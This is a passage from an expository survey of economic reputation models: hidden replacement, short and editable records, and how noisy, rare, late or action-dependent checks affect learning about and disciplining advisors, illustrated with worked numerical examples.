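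*Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds news of this kind to the chain-store game. In each town, the competitor stays out if the store's reputation is above a certain cutoff. Without news, the cutoff in the early towns falls towards zero as the number of towns grows, so in a long enough game even a tiny suspicion of toughness keeps competitors away. With news, this happens only if a fight costs less than a certain threshold. The threshold stays finite however patient the store becomes, although the value of deterring everybody forever grows without limit. If fights cost enough, a tiny suspicion of toughness therefore won't keep competitors away, however patient the store is.

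### Hidden replacement

According to Mailath and Samuelson, reputations disappear because someone who updates by Bayes' rule and has unlimited informative observations will eventually learn anything that stays fixed. A reputation can last if one of these conditions fails, most obviously if the type changes over time.

Suppose the restaurant's owner may replace the cook without telling anyone. Each evening this happens with probability r, and a share m of new cooks are committed. Then

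tomorrow's reputation = (1 − r) × (reputation after tonight's meal) + r × m.

However bad the record, the reputation cannot fall below rm, because the cook who earned it may have left. If the owner replaces the cook once in 10,000 evenings on average and a tenth of new cooks are committed, the floor is one in 100,000. Even at this floor, a hard-working cook can expect only about 51 cheap orders, because −ln(1/100,000) is just 11.5, plus a few more because customers never stop suspecting that the cook has been replaced.

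Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, turned this idea into payoff bounds that hold after every history. If the cook's discount factor is 0.999, including the risk of losing her job, she can expect at least 1.90 even after the worst possible run of meals. That is more than the 1.83 available to a cook whom everybody knows to be normal. If replacement is too rare, the floor on her reputation is so low that rebuilding it takes too long, and if replacement is too common, the record is weak evidence about the current cook. The paper shows that the bounds approach the commitment payoff as the player becomes more patient and replacement becomes rarer, as long as replacement does not become rare too quickly.

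These bounds protect the cook, but her customers may do much less well. Mailath and Samuelson illustrate this with a model adapted from work by the economist Christopher Phelan, in which customers can see the cook's effort. Suppose the replacement rate is 1% and a tenth of new cooks are committed. An evening of low effort puts the cook's reputation at its floor of 0.1%. Each evening of high effort then roughly doubles it, and nine in a row bring it to 94%. On the way up, a normal cook mixes high and low effort so that customers always consider the two equally likely, and most of her attempts end early. If she reaches 94%, she slacks at once and her reputation drops back to 0.1%. Her reputation never disappears for good, but it gives customers little protection because she abuses it as soon as they are confident.

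Replacement can also encourage good work when customers fear that a firm is incompetent. In an earlier model by Mailath and Samuelson, a firm is either normal or inept. An inept firm always makes little effort, and a normal firm works hard to show that it is not inept. If types were fixed, customers would eventually become almost sure that the firm was competent. A bad result would then barely change their opinion, and the firm could make less effort. Customers stay watchful because an inept firm might have taken over. The economist Bengt Holmström had already used changing ability in this way in 1982 to explain why managers keep trying to impress the market. For advice, it matters whether receivers know that the adviser has changed, and they may not if, for example, a company updates an AI model and keeps its name.

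Receivers may instead decide on the replacement themselves. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) studies voters who see a politician's noisy results and either keep him or draw a new one from a pool. Some politicians always work hard, and the rest are opportunists who like office but dislike effort. If opportunists dislike effort only slightly, results are informative and politicians are patient, there is an equilibrium in which even opportunists always work. But in other equilibria, opportunists keep returning to office and shirking, because voters sometimes dismiss a politician with a good reputation when they expect him to exploit it.

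If conditions are too poor for opportunists to work hard all the time, every equilibrium eventually leads to a good politician staying in office permanently. Opportunists shirk, their results reveal them, and voters replace them until a good politician builds a strong enough record to stay. Losing a reputation is useful here because voters can act on the loss. Kartik and colleagues assume that voters lose little by replacing a politician and that the pool always contains more good ones. Both assumptions may fail for advice if the available advisors all have the same interests.

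### Short records and ratings

A reputation can also survive because receivers see too little of the past. Mailath and Samuelson present a simple case of a model by the economist Qingmin Liu in which each customer sees only how hard the cook worked the evening before. If at least half of all cooks are committed, there is one equilibrium in which a normal cook slacks whenever the previous customer got high effort. After an evening of low effort, she works hard half the time, so overall she works hard on one evening in three. At a discount factor of 0.9, customers who see low effort order the expensive dish 44% of the time. This pattern can continue forever because a customer who sees high effort can't tell whether the cook has worked hard for thousands of evenings in a row or only for one.

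Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz extended this to records that cover the last K periods. In their model, an opportunistic player switches at random between good and bad behaviour until all K entries are good, then immediately exploits the reputation by behaving badly and has to rebuild it. If K is large enough, a very patient player can expect about the commitment payoff after any history.

Longer records do not always help consumers. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2023) models a seller whose consumers see how many times he made high and low effort in the last K periods, but not in what order or how long he has been in business. It assumes that effort costs the seller less when consumers trust him. A patient seller can then secure about his commitment payoff in every equilibrium, even if K is 1. But consumers are guaranteed nearly the best possible outcome only if K is below a cutoff.

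A longer record lets more consumers see each lapse but gives each of them less reason to react to it. Suppose consumers can see a seller's last ten periods, and he slacks once in every ten. A consumer who sees one lapse knows that he is not the commitment type, but she also thinks the chance of a lapse today is only about one in ten, so she buys anyway. Since nobody punishes a single lapse, the seller has an incentive to continue. If the record covered only two periods, one lapse would suggest that he slacks half the time, and she might well refuse to buy.

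A rating agency can deliberately limit what customers see. In a 2011 model by the economist Mehmet Ekmekci, which Mailath and Samuelson summarise, the agency observes the noisy results and publishes one of a finite number of ratings, and customers see only the latest. The cook works hard as long as her rating is good. After enough bad results the agency lowers it and customers order the cheap dish for a while. This punishment is rare, but the prospect of it keeps her working. Customers never get enough information to tell whether a well-rated cook is committed or merely afraid of a downgrade, and they don't need to, because she works hard in either case. A patient cook's payoff stays close to 2 whatever has happened before.

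Customers must still suspect that the cook may be committed, because if everybody knew that she was normal, no rating system could lift her payoff above 1.83. Ekmekci also constructs one good equilibrium but does not show that all equilibria are good. The model assumes that the agency has no interests and always applies its rule, so customers have to trust whoever rates the cook instead of the cook herself.

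Customers with the full record may also misread it. The economists Philippe Jehiel and Larry Samuelson study customers who think that a normal cook works hard with the same probability every evening, whatever has happened before. These customers count good and bad evenings, and order the expensive dish if the balance is good enough. A patient cook works hard until the balance reaches that point. Afterwards she slacks as often as she can without letting it fall below that point, and customers never realise that her behaviour depends on their count. Her average payoff approaches 2.5, more than she could get by promising to work hard every evening.

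### Records that the player can edit

In all of these models, the record is incomplete but nobody tampers with it. In practice, online sellers can pay customers to delete bad reviews, or threaten to sue them if they don't. Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, shows that such tampering can destroy cooperation in a large population where strangers meet in pairs and see each other's records. The model has no commitment types, and good behaviour depends entirely on how people treat somebody with a good record.

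If players can erase entries from their records, a player can behave badly, delete the evidence and start the next period with the same record as before, so his prospects never get worse. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if it improves his prospects by some minimum amount, and there is a limit to how good they can get. For example, if payoffs lie between 0 and 3, cooperating lowers his current payoff by 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, each cooperative act must raise his expected average payoff from then on by about 0.01, so he can cooperate at most about 300 times on average. This limit is the same however long he stays, so very long-lived players almost never cooperate.

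Letting players add false entries to their records leads to the same result if the signals are noisy. A player who can do this can give himself today any record he could have later, so his prospects never improve. He cooperates only to avoid a bad entry that would worsen them, but noise sometimes causes one anyway, and his prospects can worsen only a limited number of times.

Honest players do not solve the problem. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023), an honest firm always supplies high quality and never deletes records, while an opportunistic firm can delete evidence of low quality for less than high quality would cost. Consumers see the remaining entries but not the firm's age. Since bad entries can be deleted, a firm can prove its honesty only by having a long record. If firms live long, honest ones usually have very long records, so a firm with a short record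 looks suspicious. An opportunistic firm still has some incentive to build a reputation, and once its good record is long enough, it earns more than the commitment payoff. But building that record takes so long that the firm's lifetime average payoff is close to what it would get if consumers never trusted it, even if only a small fraction of firms are opportunistic.

Limiting what honest firms show also doesn't help. Pei lets honest firms commit to any rule for disclosing part of their record, such as half of it, and finds that a long-lived opportunist never does better than if consumers saw no records. Pei cites evidence that 99.3% of reviews on eBay are positive although many buyers are dissatisfied. A buyer who knows this learns little from another good review, and a seller who earned all its good reviews honestly cannot easily show that it did.

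## Learning about an advisor from noisy, rare or late checks

Someone who takes advice has to rely on feedback about the state to judge the advisor, whereas a customer can judge a cook by tasting the meal. The easiest case to analyse is when the advisor knows the state exactly and the receiver always learns it right afterwards.

### When one lie is enough

In Sobel's 1985 model, the advisor is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, whose interests are the exact opposite of the receiver's. Friends are never wrong, so a single false message proves that the advisor is an enemy, and the receiver stops listening. Until then, each true message makes the advisor look more like a friend. An enemy can therefore exploit the receiver's trust only once and has to choose when to do it.

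A two-round example illustrates her choice. In each round the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the receiver picks a number between 0 and 1. He loses the square of the distance between his number and the state, and an enemy gains whatever he loses. At the start he thinks the advisor is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy. The second round matters x times as much as the first.

Let ℓ be the probability the receiver gives to the first message being false. His best choice is a number at distance ℓ from the message. An enemy who lies in the first round earns (1 − ℓ)² at once and x/4 later, because the receiver then ignores her and picks 0.5. If she tells the truth, she earns only ℓ² at once. But her reputation rises to 0.5/(1 − ℓ), and she earns x/[4(1 − ℓ)²] by lying in the second round.

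In equilibrium these totals are equal. If he were sure that even an enemy would start with the truth, he would believe her fully, so she would do better to lie immediately. When the two rounds matter equally, the enemy lies in the first round 68% of the time. When the second round matters five times as much, she does so only 37% of the time, because she gains more from having his trust later.

Perfect information can also keep a merely biased advisor honest. Morris points out that if the advisor's signal were never wrong and the advisor cared enough about later decisions, there would be an equilibrium in which both biased and unbiased advisors told the truth, because the receiver would treat any false message as proof of bias. The same kind of threat keeps a cook working hard when customers can see into the kitchen.

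### Honest mistakes

The threat depends on honest advisors never being wrong. Otherwise a mismatch between message and state may be a lie or a mistake, and errors in the feedback add more mismatches. If the advisor's signal is wrong with probability g and the feedback is wrong with probability f, and the two errors are independent, an honest advisor's message disagrees with the feedback with probability

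e = g(1 − f) + f(1 − g).

If the advisor is right 80% of the time and the investor judges her by a price that is right 75% of the time, e is 35%. If the advisor and the price are each wrong only 5% of the time, e is still 9.5%.

Morris notes that reputation could enforce honesty if the advisor could later prove what signal she had seen. The receiver would then compare her message with her signal, and it wouldn't matter whether the signal was right. This might work for a doctor whose advice rests on a laboratory result in the patient's file, but not for an expert's overall judgement, which leaves nothing to inspect. Without such proof, the receiver can mistake a lie for an honest error, as in Benabou and Laroque's market model.

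### Applying the theorem to advice

Cripps and colleagues wrote their theorem for a player who chooses an action without first receiving private information. Applying it to advice means treating the advisor's rule for turning her signal into a message as her action. The receiver then observes both the message and the feedback each round, and his action is a plan for what to do after each message. Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, similarly describes an advisor's behaviour as a map from states to messages.

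With two possible signals and two messages, the advisor can follow one of four fixed rules. The table shows the record each rule would produce if good and bad assets are equally common and e is 10%.

| Rule | Says "buy" when feedback is good | Says "buy" when feedback is bad | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the signal honestly | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Report the opposite | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
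| Always say "buy" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Never say "buy" | 0% | 0% | 0 |

These rules break the identification condition in its original form. An advisor who reports honestly half the time and reports the opposite the other half says "buy" in 50% of cases, whatever the feedback. An advisor who tosses a coin to choose between always and never saying "buy" does the same, so no amount of feedback could distinguish the two.

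But the receiver doesn't need to distinguish them, because neither is honest. The proof needs identification for only one step, which infers that two types expected to produce the same evidence are also expected to behave the same way. That step holds as long as no mixture of the other three rules produces the same record as honesty, and the last column shows that none does. A mixture's difference is the weighted average of its rules' differences, so an advisor who uses dishonest rules a share w of the time lowers the difference by at least 80w points. Her record can therefore look almost honest only if she is honest almost all the time.

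The rest of the argument then carries over under three further conditions. Every pair of message and feedback must be possible, which is true if e is above zero. The receiver must have a single best response to honest advice. And a biased advisor whom he trusts must gain from lying. A biased advisor then almost certainly loses her reputation for honesty eventually. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, use the theorem to draw the same conclusion about an institution that makes regular public announcements.

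Counting how often an advisor was right can be a poor way to use the record. Suppose nine assets in ten are good, the receiver learns exactly which ones, and the advisor's signal is right 80% of the time for good and bad assets alike. An honest advisor is then right 80% of the time, while someone who always says "buy" is right 90% of the time. The receiver can tell them apart by comparing how often each says "buy" for good assets and for bad ones. The gap is 60 percentage points for the honest advisor and zero for the other.

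Identification can also fail because the feedback is too coarse. An investor might learn only whether a fund made or lost money, while his advisor can tell excellent funds from adequate ones. If the two kinds are equally common and equally likely to make money, an advisor who swaps the labels produces the same record as an honest one, so her reputation would never suffer, however many funds he checked.

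An experiment suggests that people notice which of their lies others can catch. In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2020) had experts make announcements to investors, who could detect some lies afterwards but not others. When experts could build a reputation, they told fewer detectable lies but just as many deniable ones. Competition between experts never protected investment, and without reputation it led to more detectable lies. A clean record should therefore reassure a receiver only about the kinds of lies his checks would have caught.

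### How many checks it takes

We can calculate how long exposure takes in a simple case. Suppose a biased advisor lies in 10% of cases, equally often in each direction, and the receiver knows that biased advisors do this. An honest advisor's messages disagree with the feedback with probability e. A lie turns what would have been a match into a mismatch, and the reverse, so a biased advisor's mismatch rate is

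m = e + 0.1(1 − 2e).

As in the cook's case, the speed of learning is the relative entropy between the two types' records. If the advisor is biased, the log odds that she is honest fall on average by

m ln(m/e) + (1 − m) ln[(1 − m)/(1 − e)]

per check. When e is 10%, m is 18% and the fall is about 0.0295. Going from even odds to 1:99 therefore takes about 156 checks.

| Honest advisor's mismatch rate (e) | Biased advisor's mismatch rate | Checks needed to go from 50% to 1% | Answers needed if 5% are checked |
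|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 28 | 560 |
| 5% | 14% | 78 | 1,570 |
| 10% | 18% | 156 | 3,120 |
| 20% | 26% | 437 | 8,730 |
| 30% | 34% | 1,235 | 24,700 |
| 40% | 42% | 5,540 | 111,000 |
| 50% | 50% | never | never |

Noise slows learning in two ways. It hides some of the lies, so at e = 30%, a lie rate of 10% raises the mismatch rate by only four percentage points. It also makes each mismatch weaker evidence of lying. A mismatch multiplies the odds of honesty by 0.56 at e = 10%, but by 0.88 at e = 30%. At e = 50%, the feedback carries no information, so the odds never change.

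These are averages, and individual results vary a good deal by chance. At e = 10%, about 8% of biased advisors would still have a reputation above 50% after 156 checks. Raising an honest advisor's reputation from 50% to 99% takes about 184 checks, slightly more than exposing a biased one.

An advisor who rarely lies, like a cook who rarely slacks, lasts disproportionately longer and tells more lies in total. At e = 10%, an advisor who lies in 20% of cases falls to a reputation of 1% after about 44 checks, having told nine lies. One who lies in 5% of cases lasts 574 checks and tells 29 lies, and one who lies in 1% of cases lasts more than 13,000 checks and tells about 130. A patient advisor may therefore gain more from a reputation by lying rarely.

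The assumption that the receiver knows e may be the least realistic part of the calculation. If 18% of messages appear wrong, he may have a biased advisor and feedback with e = 10%, or an honest advisor and feedback with e = 18%. When lies go equally in both directions, the two cases produce identical records, and more checks of the same kind won't help. He needs to estimate e separately, for example by checking the same answers twice in independent ways or by looking at the record of an advisor he already knows to be honest and equally well informed.

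A receiver needs fewer checks if he knows which way a biased advisor leans. Suppose she lies in 10% of cases as before, but always by saying "buy". Her unjustified "buy" messages then make up 14% of all checked cases, compared with 5% for an honest advisor, while mistaken "don't buy" messages become slightly rarer. A receiver who counts the two kinds of mismatch separately needs about 71 checks instead of 156. At e = 30%, he needs 175 instead of 1,235. Part of this gain comes from how often she says "buy", which is 60% of the time even though only half of all assets are good.

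### Rare checks

If the receiver checks a random 5% of answers, he needs 20 times as many answers to collect the same evidence. With one question a day and e = 10%, it would take about eight and a half years to lower a biased advisor's reputation from 50% to 1%, and she would tell about 312 lies in that time. At e = 30%, it would take 68 years.

The theorem still applies when some answers go unchecked, because we can treat "no check" as a third possible result of the feedback. Honest advice still produces a record that no other rule can match, so in principle checking one answer in a thousand is enough to end a false reputation eventually. Identification is a yes-or-no condition, so it doesn't show whether this would take 156 answers or 156,000.

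Rare checks also weaken deterrence. Suppose each lie gains a biased advisor 1. If the receiver checks a share c of the answers, a lie raises the probability of a recorded mismatch by c(1 − 2e). A recorded mismatch must therefore cost her at least

1/[c(1 − 2e)]

in later business to make a lie unprofitable. If he checks everything and e is 10%, this is only 1.25. If he checks 5%, it is 25, and at e = 30% it rises to 50.

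The penalty cannot be larger than what the advisor has to lose. Suppose she gets 2 less per round when she is ignored than when she is trusted, and her discount factor is 0.95. If the person she advises stops trusting her for ever from the next round on, she loses 2 × 0.95/0.05 = 38. That is enough to deter lying when the required penalty is 25, but not when it is 50. In the second case, she would lie even if a single mismatch permanently ended his trust in her.

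An advisor who gives in to this threat and never lies is still sometimes penalized through bad luck, as the hard-working cook was. Her average loss per round is at least e/(1 − 2e), which is 0.125 at e = 10% and 0.75 at e = 30%. This minimum is the same whether he checks every answer or one in twenty, because with rarer checks he needs larger penalties but imposes them less often. So as long as she has enough to lose, the accuracy of the checks matters more here than their frequency.

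### Late checks

Delay affects learning much less than rarity does. If every check arrives 20 rounds late, a receiver who needs 156 checks has them after 176 rounds. A fixed delay should therefore not change the theorem's long-run conclusion.

Delay has a larger effect on incentives, because a penalty that comes D rounds late has a weight of only δᴰ. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, a delay of 20 rounds lowers the weight to 0.36, so the largest possible penalty in the example falls from 38 to 13.6. If the receiver checks 5% of answers at e = 10%, the required penalty is 25, and a delay of nine rounds is enough to make the threat fail. Checking more often can make up for the delay. If he checks every answer, the required penalty is 1.25, and the threat still works with a delay of up to 66 rounds.

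In the meantime, the advisor can exploit whatever trust she has. If e = 10% and the receiver expects biased advisors to lie every time, an advisor who does so will see her reputation fall from 50% to 1% after about three checks. With a delay of 20 rounds, she could tell about 23 lies before it fell that far. The verdicts don't deter her if she plans to retire before the first ones arrive.

Waiting sometimes makes feedback more accurate, since an investment's result after ten years usually reveals more than its result after one. Suppose the receiver can check every answer immediately with e = 30%, or after 100 rounds with e = 10%. The slow checks are better for finding out who is biased, because they need about 256 rounds in total instead of 1,235. But they are useless for deterrence, because at a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 38 that comes 100 rounds late is worth 0.22 today, well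 below the 1.25 required. The quick checks need a penalty of only 2.5, which the receiver can easily impose. A receiver who can make both kinds of check therefore has good reason to do so.

### When every state comes to light

Even when an advisor is perfectly informed and feedback is immediate and exact, a receiver may learn about her slowly, because he sees only what she says in the state that occurs. If she recommends a good asset, he still doesn't know what she would have said about a bad one. And if the type she imitates sometimes lies, catching her in a lie doesn't prove which type she is.

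Mathevet and colleagues study a sender who always wants the receiver to take a high action, such as buying, while the receiver wants to do so only if the state is high. Suppose the state is high 30% of the time. The commitment type recommends the high action in every high state and in a fixed share of low states. Receivers who are sure they face this type follow its recommendations as long as that share is below 3/7, or about 43%. The sender therefore has a reputation for being honest to a certain degree. An honest sender gets the high action 30% of the time, but one that could bind itself to lying in just under 43% of low states could get it almost 60% of the time.

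Their calculations and proofs describe how a normal sender manages this kind of reputation in the equilibrium that is best for it. When its reputation is very high, it recommends the high action in every low state, and receivers still follow the recommendation. At lower reputations, it chooses at random between lying and telling the truth. With rare exceptions, it tells the truth less often as its reputation improves. A receiver who relies on a sender's excellent record may therefore be trusting it just when the sender has decided to use up that reputation by lying.

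Mathevet and colleagues show that, for any fixed discount factor, a sender does poorly by imitating a type whose rate of lying is too close to the most receivers will tolerate, unless the sender's reputation is already extremely high. This is presumably because receivers who are close to indifferent stop following the sender's recommendations as soon as they have a small doubt about its type.

Pei replaces the commitment type with senders who dislike lying to different degrees. Getting the high action is worth 1 to every sender, and lying has a psychological cost between 0 and 1 that only the sender knows. All of them would therefore lie to a receiver who believed them. Receivers see every past state and message. If the state is high 30% of the time and C is the highest lying cost that receivers consider possible, the most that a very patient sender with lying cost c can earn on average is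 about

0.3 × [1 + (C − c)/(0.6 + 0.4C)].

A sender with no qualms earns up to 0.46 if C is 0.4 and up to 0.56 if C is 0.8. As C approaches 1, this maximum approaches the 0.6 that the sender could earn by binding itself to its best rule. The sender with the strongest qualms earns only 0.3, the same as it would by always telling the truth. Senders with weaker qualms therefore benefit from the suspicion that a sender may have a conscience.

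To reach these payoffs, the less scrupulous senders must repeatedly exploit their private information without fully revealing it. They can do this in the equilibria that Pei constructs because the most scrupulous sender also lies occasionally. A lie therefore lowers a sender's reputation without destroying it, and the sender can rebuild it by telling the truth. The less scrupulous types lie for certain only when receivers are almost sure they face the most scrupulous one. Eventually, receivers stop learning about the sender. The theorem on disappearing reputations doesn't rule this out, because the most scrupulous sender chooses when to lie and is not a commitment type.

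Pei also considers ethical types, for whom lying costs more than the high action is worth. Adding an ethical type with a very high lying cost can reduce what dishonest senders earn. The other ethical types could imitate the new one, so an equilibrium must give them at least what they would get from imitation. This limits how often those types can lie, so dishonest senders can lie less often while still looking like them.

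### What exposure does to incentives

Morris separates two benefits that a receiver gets from following an advisor's record. The discipline effect is that a biased advisor gives less biased advice to protect her reputation. The sorting effect is that the receiver learns whether she is biased. Following the record can also do harm, since a good advisor may shade her advice to avoid looking biased. Over a long relationship, sorting weakens discipline. The more the receiver has learned about the advisor, the less another message can change his view of her, and the less reason a biased advisor has to limit her bias.

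The pattern appears even in Morris's two-round model. In an example where signals are right 75% of the time and the second decision matters ten times as much to the biased advisor as the first, she lies most of the time if her reputation is very low or very high. She tells the truth more often, to build her reputation, when it is in between and her message can still make a difference. If the two decisions matter equally to her, she always recommends the action she prefers, whatever her reputation.

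Good feedback therefore exposes a biased advisor sooner, but exposure also removes the reputation that gave her a reason to be honest. If the receiver checks every answer from the advisor who lies in 10% of cases, he finds her out after about 156 rounds and 16 lies at e = 10%, and after 1,235 rounds and 124 lies at e = 30%. The more accurate checks are clearly preferable if he can replace her with somebody better. If he can't, and she babbles once he knows her type, they may deprive him of more than a thousand rounds of advice that is honest 90% of the time. This comparison probably makes poor feedback look better than it is, though, because an advisor who faced weaker checks would have less reason to limit her lies to 10%.

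As with the cook, an advisor who has been exposed may still behave well, because the receiver can threaten to ignore her if she lies again. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026) examine such threats in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, where an expert and a decision-maker know each other's interests and deal with each other indefinitely. Their example is a minister who depends on a senior official and can't dismiss him. If the truth always comes out, the minister could in theory get complete honesty by threatening to ignore the official for ever after one lie. But this punishment would hurt them both, so after a lie they would both prefer to start again, and an official who foresees this has little reason to fear the threat.

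Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that this temptation to renegotiate rules out every equilibrium close to the minister's best outcome. The most the minister can get involves a compromise, such as one where the official tells the truth and the minister gives him part of what he wants instead of using the information entirely for his own ends. In one of their models, this compromise is worse for the minister the more biased the official is, but it is always better for him than getting no information.

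## When feedback depends on what the receiver does and believes

So far, the receiver's decisions have not affected which answers he could check, but in practice they often do. A patient who declines an operation never learns whether it would have helped, and an investor who refuses to fund a private venture may never learn whether it would have made money. Such a receiver gets feedback only on the advice he follows, so if he stops trusting the advisor, he no longer gets the evidence that could change his mind.

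The theorem on disappearing reputations does not apply here because it requires signals that distinguish between the advisor's rules of behaviour whatever the receiver does. Once the receiver ignores the advisor, he sees no outcomes that could help him tell an honest advisor from a biased one, so her reputation can stay where it was. This matters little for a biased advisor, who has lost her influence anyway, but an honest advisor may lose hers through bad luck and never get it back.

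### An honest advisor who gets no second chance

Suppose an advisor recommends one private venture each month. Two thirds of an honest advisor's ventures succeed, compared with one third of a biased advisor's. The investor considers only the current decision and funds a venture if he thinks its chance of success is above one half, which requires the advisor's reputation to be above 50%. If he doesn't fund it, nobody learns how it would have done.

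Each success doubles the odds that the advisor is honest, and each failure halves them. If her reputation starts at 80%, or odds of 4:1, two initial failures bring the odds down to 1:1, and the investor stops. An honest advisor has a one in nine chance of failing the first two times. The investor also stops if her failures outnumber her successes by two at any later time, which raises an honest advisor's total chance of losing him to one in four.

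This figure follows from Bayes' rule. Any record that lowers the odds that an advisor is honest from 4:1 to 1:1 is a quarter as likely to come from an honest advisor as from a biased one. A biased advisor is certain to produce such a record eventually, so an honest one produces it with probability 1/4. The reputation of an honest advisor with such a record then stays at 50% forever, although two thirds of her later recommendations would have succeeded.

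An investor who expects to need advice for many years might fund a few unpromising ventures to learn more about his advisor. If he continued until the odds reached 1:4, he would wrongly drop only one honest advisor in 16. But some risk remains as long as there are any odds at which he would give up.

### When the client's effort changes the evidence

Lukyanov and Vlasova (2026), in *Endogenous Vindication*, study a case where the advisor can stop the flow of evidence. Her reputation concerns her ability, which neither she nor her clients know. She assesses each client's project, and high-ability advisors assess projects more accurately. After a favourable assessment she can release or withhold a certificate, which the client needs to start the project. If she releases it, he chooses how much effort to make. An unsound project always fails, and a sound one succeeds with probability e, which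 depends on his effort.

A failure counts more heavily against the advisor when the client worked hard, because if he hardly tried, the failure may be his own fault. Suppose favourable assessments are right 90% of the time at high ability and 60% at low ability. A success multiplies the odds of high ability by 1.5, whatever the client's effort e. A failure multiplies them by (1 − 0.9e)/(1 − 0.6e). Starting from 75%, a failure therefore lowers her reputation to 74% if e is 0.2, but to 62% if e is 0.8. Clients work harder for an advisor they trust, so a failure does more damage to an advisor with a good reputation.

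The advisor cares about her clients' gains and about her income from routine work, which rises with her reputation. Her expected reputation after a project equals her reputation before it, so each project is a gamble on future income. If she dislikes risk enough, she withholds the certificate. Nobody learns anything from this, so she faces the same choice at every later project and withholds the certificate each time.

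Lowering the cost of effort can therefore end advice. Lukyanov and Vlasova prove that, for any discount factor, there are cases where an advisor at her starting reputation releases every favourable certificate if effort is expensive, but none if it is somewhat cheaper. Their proof uses quadratic effort costs that are not too far apart and an advisor whose aversion to risk doesn't depend on her income. She must also be sufficiently averse to risk and care enough about her career. The theorem doesn't show that this reversal is common. It can't happen if clients' effort stays the same when its cost falls, or if only the fixed cost of starting a project falls.

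Lukyanov and Vlasova define permanent false distrust as what happens when testing ends while clients are still unsure of a high-ability advisor. If she releases certificates only when her reputation is above a cutoff, the probability of false distrust is less than the ratio of the cutoff odds to her starting odds, much as in the venture example. The probability is at least that ratio times the factor, below 1, by which a failure multiplies a fully trusted advisor's odds. With a starting reputation of 89%, a cutoff of 67% and an e of 0.8 under full trust, the probability is between 13% and 25%.

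Some advisors have no single cutoff, and for them a success can end the testing. For example, extra income may matter much less to an advisor once she can pay her mortgage. A success may bring her to about that level, where she could lose a lot from another project but gain little. Lukyanov and Vlasova construct such a case, in which high-ability advisors who start below that level are certain never to establish their ability.

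Even rare outside reports prevent permanent mistakes, provided they arrive whether or not the client follows advice. If the results of the advisor's routine work become public with any fixed probability, however small, clients eventually learn her ability. When such reports are rare enough, a silent high-ability advisor also eventually starts releasing certificates again. But if reports arrive once in 1,000 periods, she stays silent for at least 1,000 periods on average. At a discount factor of 0.95, clients then get at most about 2% of the value they would get from an advisor they knew to be excellent. In the venture example, an investor who learned the outcome of one in every 1,000 declined ventures would take 3,000 months on average, or 250 years, to return to the honest advisor.

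### Sources that avoid being checked

Sources may hold back information even if they don't mind risk. In 1998, *Newsweek* decided not to run its reporter's story about President Clinton and Monica Lewinsky, and the much less influential Drudge Report published it instead. *Newsweek*'s editor later said that an error could have been "a mortal blow to Newsweek's reputation". *A Theory of Media Self-Silence* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2015) explains such decisions with a model in which publishing a scandal can lead someone to establish the truth, but silence never does.

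In the model, a newspaper is either excellent, with sources that are always right, or ordinary, with sources that are right with probability γ. Scandals exist half the time, and excellent papers always report what they know. The editor of an ordinary paper wants readers to think it is excellent. If he publishes a false scandal and the truth comes out, the paper's reputation falls to zero.

Suppose γ is 60%, readers initially see a 75% chance that the paper is excellent, and published scandals are checked half the time. The editor then suppresses 39% of the scandals his sources report, the rate at which publishing and silence are equally good for him. Silence leaves the paper with a reputation of 68%. Publishing raises it to 83% if there is no check and to 89% if a check confirms the story, but there is a 40% chance that the story is false.

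More frequent checks make him publish less. He suppresses 18% of scandals if the chance of a check is one quarter, and all of them if a check is certain. A good reputation has a similar effect because it gives the paper more to lose. If readers started at 50% instead of 75%, he would suppress only a third of scandals when checks are certain.

The problem comes from checking only what the newspaper publishes. If rival newspapers may uncover the scandals it suppresses, silence is risky too. If the truth comes out half the time after publication and 40% of the time after silence, the same editor publishes every scandal his sources report. A receiver who wants to hear bad news should therefore also check some cases where the advisor said nothing.

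### Customers who walk away

Fear of losing customers can make a well-meaning expert useless from the start. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) uses the example of a car mechanic. Each car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Say a motorist gains 1 from the right repair and loses 2 from the wrong one. He can also drive away, which gives both sides 0. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as the motorist, and a bad one replaces every engine. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic has done, but not whether the cars needed them.

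Suppose motorists initially see a 1% chance that the mechanic is bad. If good mechanics are honest, they replace half of the engines, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. The probability is 56% after seven replacements in a row and 72% after eight. A motorist won't hire him if the probability is above two thirds, so an eighth replacement would end his business. With no customers, he would never have another chance to show that he also does tune-ups.

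A good mechanic who has replaced seven engines in a row may find that the next car needs a new engine too. If he replaces it, he gains 1 today and nothing afterwards. If he does a useless tune-up instead, he loses 2 today but proves that he is good, because a bad mechanic never does tune-ups. Wolitzky (2024), in the lecture *Reputation in Markets*, shows when the tune-up is worthwhile. With these payoffs, and if motorists always hire a mechanic who has proved himself, the discount factor must exceed 3/4.

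The eighth motorist can foresee this. A good mechanic would give him a tune-up and a bad one a new engine, whatever his car needed, so he doesn't hire the mechanic. The seventh replacement would therefore end the mechanic's business, which gives a good mechanic the same temptation after six. The same reasoning applies to each earlier motorist, back to the first, so nobody ever hires the mechanic, although he is 99% likely to want what they want. Without the assumption that motorists always hire a proven mechanic, the mechanic may get some work, but a good mechanic's highest possible payoff still approaches zero as he becomes more patient.

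Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, trace the collapse to two features. First, when a customer walks away, later customers can't see how the expert would have behaved. The cook in the restaurant game could win over sceptics because even those who ordered the cheap dish got a meal that others could judge. Second, any behaviour that makes customers want to hire the expert sometimes looks like a bad expert's behaviour. Telling later motorists whether past repairs worked doesn't solve the problem unless this information is perfectly accurate.

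Mechanics who are honest whatever their incentives can prevent the collapse, but only if there are enough of them. With the payoffs above, motorists always hire if they think the chance that a mechanic is this type is above one third. If both this type and bad mechanics are rare, this type must be vastly more common than bad mechanics to prevent the collapse.

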